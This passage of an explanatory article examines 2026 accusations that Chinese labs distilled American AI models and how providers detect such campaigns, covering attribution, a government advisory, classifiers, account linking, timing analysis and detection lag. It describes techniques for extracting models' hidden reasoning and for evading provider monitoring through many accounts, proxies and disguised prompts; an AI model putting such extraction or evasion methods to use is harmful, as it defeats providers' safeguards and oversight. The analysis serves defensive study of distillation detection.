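OpenAI's claim has some indirect support. The operators had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in another. Earlier in September, Anthropic had reported that Moonshot did much the same to Claude. But Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had done this, and Johnson notes that outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August. Several groups evidently knew the method, so its use alone doesn't show that Moonshot was responsible.

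Providers have a reasonable security argument for not revealing how they identified someone. If a provider reveals that a folder name gave an engineer away, the next engineer will rename the folder. But this secrecy would also protect a provider that had blamed the wrong company. Google avoided the problem by naming nobody and pointing only to companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

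A few of the claims can be tested. If Kimi returned Claude's answers, a Kimi customer could have detected it by asking fingerprint questions like those Zhang and colleagues used on shadow APIs. It is too late to run that test on the requests Moonshot forwarded earlier this year, but customers who saved their conversations could still compare the replies with Kimi's and Claude's. A positive result would confirm only that Moonshot had substituted one model for another, not what it did with the text afterwards.

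Outside evidence would be especially useful because the accusers want something from the people they are addressing. OpenAI sent its memo to a congressional committee. Anthropic wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, and in February it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. The accusations may still be true, and Anthropic's are detailed enough that inventing them would be a serious risk for the company. But the companies' choices about what to publish, and when, aren't neutral.

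### The advisory and its dates

The American agencies say that the six firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their entries on the individual firms mostly list the models each one distilled and the skills it wanted, without explaining how the agencies know. The entries therefore don't provide an independent check, although in principle the agencies could have provided one, since they have investigative powers that companies lack. Their only measure of scale is billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

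It is also unclear how independent the agencies' accusations are of the providers'. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, so when it and the agencies accuse the same company, they may be relying on the same logs. Both accuse five of the six companies named in the advisory. Anthropic's reports don't mention the sixth, StepFun, which the agencies accuse of distilling Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. Anthropic also accuses Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't among the six.

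The entry on DeepSeek can't be right as it stands. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out after that, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train the original R1. They include Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

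The agencies may have meant the R1 and V3 families, since DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until the end of that year. In that case, DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 to train a later V3. But either the period or the list of models would still be wrong, because GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek may well have distilled all twelve models at some point, but the entry contains an easily spotted mistake, and readers have to take the rest of it on trust.

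The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which is a strange entry in an advisory about the extraction of restricted capabilities. OpenAI published the model's weights in 2025 for anyone to download and modify, so nobody needs a fake account to collect its outputs.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, but Anthropic's own account doesn't clearly support this. Anthropic says that, of all the misuse in its September report, only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos class. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, and its account of Moonshot names only Opus. Anthropic published only a selection of cases, so the agencies may know about a campaign it left out.

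The agencies have better support for their claim that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek had said something similar in its V3 technical report, which presented the figure as the cost of the official training run, excluding earlier research and experiments. The agencies add that the missing costs include extensive malicious distillation, but readers again have only their word for this.

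### What the accused have said

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September, saying they lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique, but only its general denial applies to the fake accounts and proxies.

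In February, DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. In June, Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's letter. Moonshot had not answered Johnson's request for comment on OpenAI's claims when the article was published. Failing to reply before publication is not an admission, and a company would struggle to rebut evidence that its accuser won't share.

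An accused company could disclose what it trained on, and DeepSeek has done so to a limited extent. In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack and cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve the model. But "external data" covers anything DeepSeek didn't produce itself, including ordinary web pages, so the phrase isn't an admission that it used OpenAI's outputs.

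## How providers look for distillation in their traffic

To detect distillation, a provider has to distinguish the distiller's requests from those of ordinary customers. It can examine one request, everything one account has sent, or many accounts together. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats protecting individual requests and investigating coordinated campaigns as separate jobs. They need different evidence, because one request can show that somebody wants the model's hidden reasoning, but it usually takes many accounts to show that somebody is collecting training data.

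### Single requests

Providers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to separate ordinary requests from attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic had built such classifiers by February 2026. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a newer version works in two stages and has blocked requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language or to write it inside particular tags. To save computing power, two-stage designs typically screen all traffic with a fast model and use a slower, more accurate one only on the requests the first flags.

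OpenAI also relies on the model itself to detect distillation. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes internal tests in which six AI models took turns trying to extract a defending model's reasoning. The defender, such as one of the GPT-6.2 models, had to judge whether each question was ordinary or an attempt to extract its reasoning.

Distillers test extraction techniques before using them at scale. Anthropic found a lab that had sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A classifier that stops 99% of such attempts would still let through about 120 out of 12,000, and the lab needs only a few. But 12,000 attempts are a strong sign of distillation if the provider realises that they come from the same source.

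Classifiers that detect attempts to extract a model's reasoning are little help when a distiller wants only ordinary answers. A request to fix a bug or grade an essay contains nothing that marks it as distillation. Neither does the data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published, which a consultancy could also send.

Suppose the consultancy saves the prompt as a template and uses it 40 times in a month, each time with a client's data. A distiller sends 10,000 variants. The wording and figures change, but every variant asks for the same kind of analysis with the same full explanation. Any single variant could pass for one of the consultancy's requests, but the full set stands out because few businesses have that many unrelated datasets to analyse and send almost no other kind of request.

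Software can group the variants even if no two of them share a sentence. It turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then looks for clusters of prompts. Anthropic similarly describes the hallmarks of distillation as huge volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. But the consultancy's 40 prompts fall in the same cluster as the distiller's 10,000, and so would the prompts of anyone who copied a popular template from a blog, so the provider still has to find out who sent which prompts.

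### Single accounts

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching how an account's usage compares with its subscription, whether a new account goes straight to maximum usage, and whether its traffic is on the scale of a large business. They don't explain these indicators at length, but the reasoning can be inferred. An account on a plan priced for one person should have quiet hours when that person is asleep. New customers usually spend some time building and testing their software before they send much traffic, whereas a distiller can start with its prompts already written.

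SecureWorld lists further signs from the advisory, including frequent switching between models and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, which the agencies call "far exceeding legitimate use". Millions might be excessive, but an airline's customer-service assistant could easily and legitimately send several thousand questions about lost luggage in a day.

The other indicators have innocent explanations too. A company that moves a finished product from GPT to Claude starts at full volume on its first day, and a developer comparing prices often switches models. Most of the indicators are also better evidence of resale or fraud than of distillation. For example, a transfer station that serves only hobbyists also runs its subscriptions around the clock.

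That may not matter much to a provider that only wants to remove the accounts, because resale and access from China already break its rules. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often lead it to remove Chinese proxy networks' accounts. One reseller account in its September report had a randomly generated email address, created shortly before use, which is suspicious regardless of what the account's customers were asking. But a provider can't work out how much a rival has distilled by counting the accounts it banned for fraud.

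Honest developers can look even more like distillers than resellers do. A company choosing between Claude and Gemini may run an evaluation by sending each model several thousand exam questions in an identical format and comparing the scores. Like a distiller collecting answers to maths problems, the company uses a new account, uses its full allowance at once, keeps to a narrow subject and asks each question once.

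Regression tests also produce a lot of repetitive traffic. After changing its software, a company resends a fixed set of prompts word for word to check that the answers haven't got worse. This repetition can help a provider tell testing from distillation, because a distiller gains little from collecting near-identical answers twice. Permitted synthetic data generation is harder to tell apart from distillation, because requests for summaries look the same whether the company is training its own summariser or a rival chatbot.

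Researchers began studying this kind of monitoring several years before ChatGPT. In 2018, Mika Juuti and colleagues at Aalto University published PRADA, a method for spotting customers who were trying to copy an image classifier. Each time a customer submitted an image, PRADA looked at the customer's earlier images that the classifier had put in the same category and measured the distance to the nearest one. With natural images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their images by slightly altering earlier ones, which distorted the curve. PRADA raised an alarm when the distances strayed too far from a bell curve. It detected every model-copying attack known at the time without a false positive.

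PRADA relies on what an ordinary customer's collection of images looks like and needs no description of malicious images, which is useful to a provider facing new kinds of attack. However, it examines each account separately. If a distiller divides 10,000 images among 1,000 accounts, each account yields at most ten distances between images, far too few to tell whether they follow a bell curve.

### What the averages conceal

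The campaigns of 2026 show how well dividing requests among many accounts evades volume limits. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the 4,000 users in OpenAI's July sample averaged four. A rule that flags any account with more than 1,000 requests in a day would miss an account that sent 670 over a whole campaign. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because a limit low enough to flag users who send four requests would flag almost everybody.

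These averages hide heavy users. If a tenth of the 24,000 accounts had sent 90% of the exchanges, those 2,400 accounts would have averaged 6,000 each and the other 21,600 about 74. A volume rule might then have stopped most of the traffic but missed most of the accounts. Neither company has published the distribution, so outsiders can't tell how close this example is to what happened.

Some distillers also made little effort to keep the volume on each account low. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each account averaged about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds day and night. By contrast, the 5,380 accounts through which Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests averaged between five and six a day. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, makes the same comparison and concludes that an ordinary per-account volume check could detect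 campaigns like Alibaba's. Moonshot's accounts would not stand out in such a check.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A provider could respond with a better detector that combines volume, subject and all the other signs into a single score for each account. But when distillers are rare, even a very good detector can flag more legitimate accounts than distilling ones. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It would flag 950 distilling accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones.

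| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 1,000 | 950 |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags are correct, which is less than 9%. In general, the share of correct flags is sp / (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of accounts that distil, s is the proportion of those that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of honest accounts it flags by mistake. When p is tiny, even a small f can produce far more false flags than correct ones because there are so many honest accounts. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Here, catching every distiller would raise the share of correct flags only to about 9.1%.

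Reducing false positives helps much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 1%, it would produce 999 false flags and still 950 correct ones, so nearly half of its flags would be right. 许 puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifier below 0.1% and says this is close to the standard of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons.

It is unclear whether the 0.1% false-alarm rate applies to requests or accounts. 许 gives the figure for the classifier that blocks extraction attempts, which suggests that Anthropic measured it on requests. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), however, cites it in connection with classifiers that ban accounts. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a programmer who sends 670 requests has a 49% chance of triggering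 at least one. That might be tolerable if the provider only refuses the request, but it would be a terrible basis for closing accounts. The harm to wrongly accused customers is one reason to look for better evidence before banning anyone.

### Linking accounts

Much of that evidence comes from other accounts. Suppose the 1,000 distilling accounts in the example form ten networks of 100, and the provider can link the accounts in each network, perhaps through shared payment cards. The same detector flags about 95 accounts in each network, compared with about one in a group of 100 honest accounts. The provider could therefore investigate only groups with ten or more flags. If the detector's mistakes were independent, fewer than one in ten million honest groups would reach that threshold, and the provider would find all ten networks with almost no false alarms.

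Even a detector that catches only 30% of distilling accounts would flag about 30 accounts in a network of 100, so it makes sense for a provider to collect signs that prove very little by themselves.

False flags are often not independent, though, which weakens this calculation. If a company runs one evaluation through 100 accounts, the detector may flag all of them for the same reason. Suppose 20 honest groups are flagged this way, and the provider investigates 30 groups in total. Two-thirds of those groups are innocent. That is much better than 91% of flags being wrong, but each mistake now affects 100 accounts. 新智元 reports that OpenAI removes whole networks together, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, so linking accounts correctly matters a great deal.

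The most obvious links between accounts are similar payment and registration details, which the agencies warn about. Shared IP addresses can also link accounts, but everyone on a university campus may appear to connect from the same few addresses, and distillers try to avoid sharing them. One of Alibaba's two pools, with nearly 5,000 accounts, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so that each account seems to belong to a different household.

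Despite this concealment, the requests were obviously connected, because Alibaba's software added the same fixed prompt to every one. Once an investigator has noticed such a prompt in one account, searching for it should turn up the others, however many email addresses and cards the operator bought. A prompt that changes each time is harder to search for, but embeddings can still group the variants together.

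Simultaneous changes in behavior can also reveal that accounts are linked. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, but if hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts all move the same narrow set of tasks to it within hours, one person or program is probably directing them.

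### What prompts alone can reveal

A careful distiller may hide every payment and network link, leaving the provider with only the prompts, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that these will always be enough. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022), Ari Karchmer studied defences that look only at a client's queries and leave honest clients free to use the model. Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can guarantee security against extraction for models that can be written as a small decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. An attacker can learn such a model using queries that no efficient test can tell from honest ones.

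The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a well-studied problem in cryptography, is as hard as researchers believe. It also concerns decision trees, and a language model is very different from a small decision tree. The theorem means that monitoring queries can't be expected to guarantee detection in general, but Anthropic could still notice a real distiller, who may put little time or effort into avoiding detection.

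*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) adapts PRADA's idea to language models. The detector converts prompts into embeddings and compares a batch of new ones with a large collection from past, honest traffic. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole API over a short period, so the method doesn't depend on a distiller using only one account. An alarm shows only that the batch differs from normal traffic, and someone still has to find out which accounts are responsible.

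Khilar also tried to find distilling accounts in a study of query monitoring. The study used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and treated each IP address as an account. Khilar planted groups of 50 distilling accounts among the real ones. Each planted account sent about 33 prompts a week, as many as a typical user, and shared no payment or network details with the others.

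Monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns. Khilar's more successful detectors compared accounts. They summarised the subjects each account asked about, removed what had been typical of honest traffic over the previous four weeks, and looked for groups of accounts whose remaining interests were similar. They raised an alarm only if the most coordinated group was unusually coordinated compared with the most coordinated groups from past weeks. On 17 weeks of data that Khilar had not used to design them, these detectors caught between 86% and 100% of campaigns that drew their prompts from a public maths dataset, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks.

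Detection was worse when the distillers filled half of each account's traffic with ordinary prompts. Two of the three detectors caught nothing. The third still caught 50–96% because it measured only which subject an account leaned towards, not how strongly. An account that asks half as many maths questions still leans towards maths, as its 49 partners do.

Honest users also send similar prompts at the same time. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problem in one evening. Distillers are noticed only if they stand out more than the most conspicuous honest group that week, a limit Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. When Khilar had three or ten honest accounts work through a standard set of maths questions, as a company evaluating a model might, they set off one of the detectors in about 80% of weeks, as often as actual distillation did. The detector had found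 an unusual shared interest in maths, which is all that the prompts could show.

Khilar also derived a limit on detection. Suppose an honest group whose prompts look exactly like the distillers' appears in a proportion π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a proportion α. Then no test based on the prompts can catch more than α/π of the campaigns. If α is 1% and a look-alike group appears in one week out of five, the limit is 5%. A better classifier can't raise it, because the two groups are identical in everything it can measure.

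Forwarded traffic comes closest to this extreme. Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude real questions from their own users, so the prompts were as varied and untidy as ordinary use. A provider might still notice that one account seems to be used by a dozen different people, or that it sends only the valuable questions. Khilar didn't simulate such a relay and considers doing so the most important open experiment.

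Hiding from detectors made distillation less effective for distillers without users to draw on. Khilar trained a small model on the material from each campaign and measured its improvement on a maths test. With 3,000 prompts from the easily detected dataset, its score rose by 10.4 percentage points. With the best campaign that escaped every detector, it rose by 4.4 points, 42% as much, because Khilar couldn't find or write enough prompts that were both useful for training and convincing as the work of real users. The result is encouraging for providers, but it comes from one tiny student model and a test of 400 problems. Student models that already had the skill and only needed to learn the answer format gained just as much from the disguised prompts as from the easily detected ones.

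The biggest obstacle to using these detectors is that distillers are a small share of real accounts. In Khilar's tests, distillers made up 14–50% of the accounts under examination. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector both caught them reliably and kept false alarms down. In the example of a million accounts, they make up 0.1%. A campaign that grew gradually was also harder to detect, because the detectors learned what was normal from recent weeks, which already included the campaign's traffic. In that test, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping old, untouched records of normal traffic for comparison.

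When one of the detectors did raise an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged were distillers, but it flagged only 12–31% of the network, so an investigator could use the flagged accounts as leads. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar could find nearly all the rest by looking for others with the same leaning, but this used thresholds that a provider could not have set without already knowing about the campaign.

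### What timing can reveal

Khilar's study of timing offers another way to extend a partial list, and it doesn't require reading prompts. An operator with many accounts needs a program, which Khilar calls the dispatcher, to decide which account sends the next request. The dispatcher leaves traces in the provider's records of when each request arrived and when its answer ended.

Eight copies of a program might share 40 accounts, with each copy sending a request from one account, waiting for the answer, then sending the next request from another. Each account would be busy about a fifth of the time, and about eight would be busy at any moment. Forty unrelated customers with the same habits would also average eight busy at a time, but the number would vary, often between five and eleven, because nobody coordinates them. With the eight copies, the number would hardly change, because each copy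 starts a request from another account as soon as one finishes.

Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. For 40 independent customers who are each busy a fifth of the time, both figures are 40 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 6.4, and the ratio is 1. For eight copies that never pause, the total is always eight, so its variance and the ratio are both zero. Real programs fall in between. The method also uses other patterns, such as accounts that always take over from the same neighbour.

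Khilar extended a partial list of a network's accounts by ranking all other accounts by how well their timing fitted with the listed ones. The starting list held 20% of the network's accounts and would have to come from another alarm. The tests used a live system with 742 accounts and records of real traffic with up to 3,069. For several types of dispatcher, the ranking placed a randomly chosen member of the network above a randomly chosen outsider 92–100% of the time within 20 minutes of traffic.

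The base-rate problem applies even here. At 92%, a typical member of the network would still have about 240 of 3,000 outsiders ranked above it, compared with none at 100%. A provider with a million accounts would therefore want to use the ranking to decide which accounts to examine next, and would need other evidence before acting on it.

Searching for networks with no starting list was harder. The detectors found two groups of 46 and 56 accounts in the real traffic with almost identical numbers of requests, which Khilar considers real relays. But a search of all the accounts missed some of the artificial networks Khilar had planted in the traffic. Some ways of dividing up the work leave no timing pattern, but they can be slow. One of them cut an operator's throughput to 55–61% of what it could otherwise achieve when usage limits were tight.

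A provider can also actively test whether accounts are linked. Khilar proposes that it secretly pick about half of all requests at random and delay the end of each answer by a fraction of a second. If a program waits for a delayed answer before sending its next request from another account, that request will be late too. Because the provider chose the delays at random, outside causes such as a homework deadline or a busy morning can't explain a correlation between the delayed answers and the late requests.

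Such a test can show that two accounts share a program, but not what the program is for. Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own accounts, and the company's timing looked exactly like a distillation campaign's. A related test from the query-monitoring study had the same problem. In that test, the provider slows down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and watches whether the group's work moves to other accounts. The test flagged distillers who moved their work in every run, but it also flagged an honest team with backup accounts 82–98% of the time.

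## Why detection comes after much of the data is taken

All of these detectors need traffic to analyse, and the distiller keeps the answer to every request that the provider uses as evidence. The detection lag is the time between a campaign's first request and the provider recognising the campaign, or the amount of data taken in that time. Even a few days can be enough for a rival to collect all the data it wanted.

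### From the first request to the announcement

After the first request, the provider needs time to gather enough evidence to flag even one account. It then has to find the rest of the network, work out who is running it and close the accounts, and it may tell the public afterwards. The order can vary. A provider can close accounts for fraud without knowing which company is behind them, or it can identify the company early and keep watching. The distiller can keep collecting data during each of these steps until the accounts close.

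OpenAI has given the most precise dates. The campaign it announced on 30 September 2026 began at a low level on 1 July and grew until 24 and 25 July. OpenAI says it had "fully disrupted" the campaign by 28 July, 27 days after it started and 64 days before the announcement.

It is less clear when OpenAI noticed. The company wrote only that the "earliest observed activity" came in the first week of July. According to Johnson, OpenAI first spotted the activity on 1 July, which would mean it saw the campaign at once and took four weeks to stop it. But OpenAI may have noticed the surge on 24 July and then found the earlier activity in its records. In that case, the campaign ran unnoticed for more than three weeks and OpenAI stopped it within four days. This seems likelier, since OpenAI had little reason to let strangers extract its models' hidden reasoning for a month.

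The number of suspicious users also rose from 4,000 on 24 and 25 July to 15,000 by the 28th. Either the campaign was growing quickly, or OpenAI was linking older accounts to it as the investigation went on.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic says this let it follow the whole process, from data generation to the model's launch. MiniMax still got more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, when it detected the campaign or when it closed the accounts.

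MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and Anthropic may have seen this as it happened or reconstructed it later from its logs. If Anthropic was already watching, it let the campaign continue, perhaps to learn more about the network. If it reconstructed the switch later, MiniMax was collecting the new model's answers before Anthropic had recognised the campaign.

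Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, which Reuters saw, is dated 10 June, five days after the end of the period it covers. Five days is a short time to investigate almost 25,000 accounts and write to two senators, so Anthropic had probably recognised the campaign before 5 June. 5 June may be when Anthropic stopped counting rather than when the campaign ended, because its September report describes traffic from Alibaba until July.

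| Campaign | Period the provider gave | When the provider noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, on Claude | None | Before MiniMax released its model | 23 February 2026 |
| Alibaba, on Claude (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | By 10 June | Late June |
| Zhipu, on Claude | Ten days in June | Not stated | September |
| DeepSeek, on Claude | 14 days in July | Not stated | September |
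| Partly attributed to Moonshot, on OpenAI's models | 1 to 28 July | Not stated | 30 September |

Some of these periods are very short. If Zhipu's exchanges were spread evenly over the ten days and the provider took a week to recognise the campaign and close the accounts, 70% of the exchanges would already have taken place.

The agencies' dates suggest much longer lags. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot had been distilling American models since at least mid-2025, and that Alibaba distilled several Claude models in late 2025. Anthropic first publicly accused Moonshot in February 2026, and its accusation against Alibaba came out in June. If the agencies are right, each company started distilling American models around half a year or more before the accusation against it became public. Anthropic may have known for some of that time, or seen the traffic without knowing whose it was.

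The table above lists only campaigns that somebody caught, so it makes providers look faster at detection than they are. CNAS thinks the real volume of distillation is probably far larger than the disclosed figures.

### Why the evidence takes time to build up

Detection takes time partly because one request proves almost nothing, and a provider has to add up many weak pieces of evidence. The standard method is a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War so that inspectors could stop testing as soon as the results were clear enough.

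After each request, the test compares how probable that request would be if it came from a distiller with how probable it would be if it came from an ordinary customer. It adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total:

S = Σ log [p(xᵢ | distiller) / p(xᵢ | ordinary customer)]

Here xᵢ is the account's i-th request. Requests typical of distillers raise S, and requests typical of ordinary customers lower it. The provider flags the account when S reaches a threshold h. If a distiller's requests raise S by d on average, the provider flags the account after about h/d requests.

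Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of ordinary requests ask for a full explanation, compared with 57% of distillers' requests. Each request that asks for one adds log(0.57/0.50), or 0.131, to the total, and each request that doesn't subtracts 0.151. A distiller's total rises by an average of 0.57 × 0.131 − 0.43 × 0.151, or roughly 0.01, per request, while an ordinary customer's falls by about the same amount. With a threshold of 9.2, the provider would flag the distiller after about 920 requests.

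The threshold h depends on how many false alarms the provider will accept. If the provider's probabilities are correct, an honest account's chance of ever reaching h is at most e⁻ʰ, which is about one in 10,000 when h is 9.2. A provider with a million honest accounts might wrongly flag about 100 of them. To reduce that to one, it would have to raise the threshold to 13.8 and wait for 1,380 requests.

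Providers have good reason to want few false alarms. Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many ways of clamping down on distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. In this test, the extra caution lets through 460 more requests per distilling account.

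An operator with many accounts can avoid most flags by limiting the requests from each account. If it stopped at 300 requests per account, the test in this example would flag fewer than 1% of its accounts. With 24,000 accounts, the number in Anthropic's February disclosure, the operator would still get 7.2 million exchanges.

If the provider knows that 100 accounts belong together, it can add up their evidence. The group then reaches 9.2 after the same 920 requests in total, or about nine from each account. At Alibaba's peak rate of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a fully linked network would send 920 requests in less than half a minute.

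But the provider has to know which accounts to add together. The more groups it tests, the more likely it is that some honest group will cross the threshold by chance. A provider might well get a million candidate groups from shared payment cards, addresses and timing. To test them all at the same overall risk, a cautious provider would add log(1,000,000), or 13.8, to the threshold. Each account in a group of 100 would then have to send 23 requests, instead of nine, before the group crossed the threshold, which is still very fast.

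Testing every possible group would not work. A million accounts contain about 10⁴⁴² groups of 100, and the same correction would raise the threshold to about 1,027. Each account would then have to send about 1,027 requests, more than the provider needed when it judged accounts one at a time. The provider therefore needs a clue that narrows the search before it can pool the evidence, and finding that clue can take an investigator days.

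In this test, the known campaigns would have taken very different amounts of time to detect. Zhipu's ten-day run used 273 accounts, which averaged about 1,100 exchanges a day each and would have passed 920 on the first day. The accounts through which Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions averaged between five and six exchanges a day, so each would have needed more than five months to reach 920. That assumes forwarded questions are as revealing as other distillation prompts, but they come from real users, so they probably add much less than 0.01 each. At 0.001 each, an account would have to send 9,200 questions.

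### How much data is enough

Whether a one-week lag matters depends on how much data the distiller needs. Two well-known results from early 2025 involved very different amounts.

In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues published s1, a model made by training an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The reasoning came from one of Google's Gemini models, which still showed its reasoning traces at the time. The researchers chose the examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. The original Qwen model solved 8 of 30 problems from a difficult American maths competition, while s1 solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it produce longer reasoning. Training on all 59,000 examples gave little further improvement.

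DeepSeek used far more data that month to distill its own R1 model into smaller ones. It trained open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, and the best Qwen version scored about 73% on the same competition. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that this dataset contained 6.4 billion tokens, or about 8,000 per sample.

A provider has almost no chance of stopping someone who needs only 1,000 examples. At its peak, the campaign OpenAI described sent that many prompts every three hours. Sending 800,000 at that rate would have taken 100 days, and OpenAI's intervention on 28 July would have come well before the end. But Alibaba sent about 800,000 exchanges every six and a half hours at its peak.

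The s1 student had already learned a great deal of mathematics in its original training, and the 1,000 examples probably taught it mainly to use that knowledge by reasoning at length. The result therefore doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model any skill. It also depended on Google showing Gemini's reasoning. Google soon hid that reasoning, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is the likely cause.

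Later work found that much larger datasets could still bring large gains. In June 2025, the OpenThoughts project trained a small Qwen model on 1.2 million examples. The model beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 15 to 21 percentage points on tests of maths, programming and science. The project also got better results from a teacher that scored lower than R1 on some benchmarks, so a stronger model isn't always a better teacher. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student unexpectedly worse, and called distillation "fundamentally a research problem".

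That makes any single figure for "enough" unreliable, but Lambert used the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 as a comparison for a modern general-purpose model. Its fine-tuning dataset had about 20 billion tokens, and he thought increasing that tenfold would be very reasonable. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together took 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he said could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the refinement after its initial training on huge amounts of text.

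The estimate is based on a guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Coding tools send files and earlier parts of the conversation with every request, so if the guess includes that material, Claude produced much less new text. The companies would also have had to throw away some of that text because it was repetitive or wrong.

CNAS applies Lambert's estimate less carefully. It says that even if the three companies in Anthropic's February report had split the tokens, the volume would exceed R1's fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company roughly 50 to 130 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's 6.4 billion. The companies also didn't take equal amounts. By the same method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset.

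Lambert thought those 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, V4, and guessed that a small team had collected them without much of the company knowing. Yet s1 improved dramatically with less than 1% as many examples. Both can be true because DeepSeek already had its own reasoning model and a working system for training it, whereas the Qwen model behind s1 had never learned to reason at length. Data can be most valuable to a lab that is just starting on a skill, and such a lab may need so little that it finishes collecting it before anyone notices.

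A distiller that uses Claude to score its student model's attempts can't collect the scores in advance, because the student hasn't made the attempts yet. The distiller needs access throughout training, which gives the provider more time to notice. Lambert doubted that DeepSeek was using Claude this way during live training, since its access was too scattered across accounts to make that practical.

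### How much of rivals' progress comes from distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim about distillation's importance. They call it the "critical core" of the six Chinese companies' model development, and say it has significantly shortened development times and reduced costs. They call it the core because of the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which show how much the companies wanted the answers but not how much the answers improved their models. The agencies don't estimate how much time or money any company saved.

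CNAS argues that the effort firms put into distillation is evidence that it works, because "it would be a remarkable strategic error" for well-funded firms to invest so much in something that didn't. This is a reasonable argument that distillation is worth more than it costs, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the benefit is, because distillation can be very cheap. When resellers offer Claude at 70–90% off, even a modest improvement may be worth paying for.

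As further evidence, CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also notes that China has few companies selling expert training data or practice environments for reinforcement learning, and suggests that Chinese labs use American models instead. In limited tests, Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved models' scores on particular benchmarks. None of this measures how much of a company's progress comes from distillation, which CNAS acknowledges would be hard to do. An analyst would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that nobody outside the company has.

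Benchmark scores don't settle the question either. According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. This could be because labs distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, or because they put most of their effort into the skills that customers pay for.

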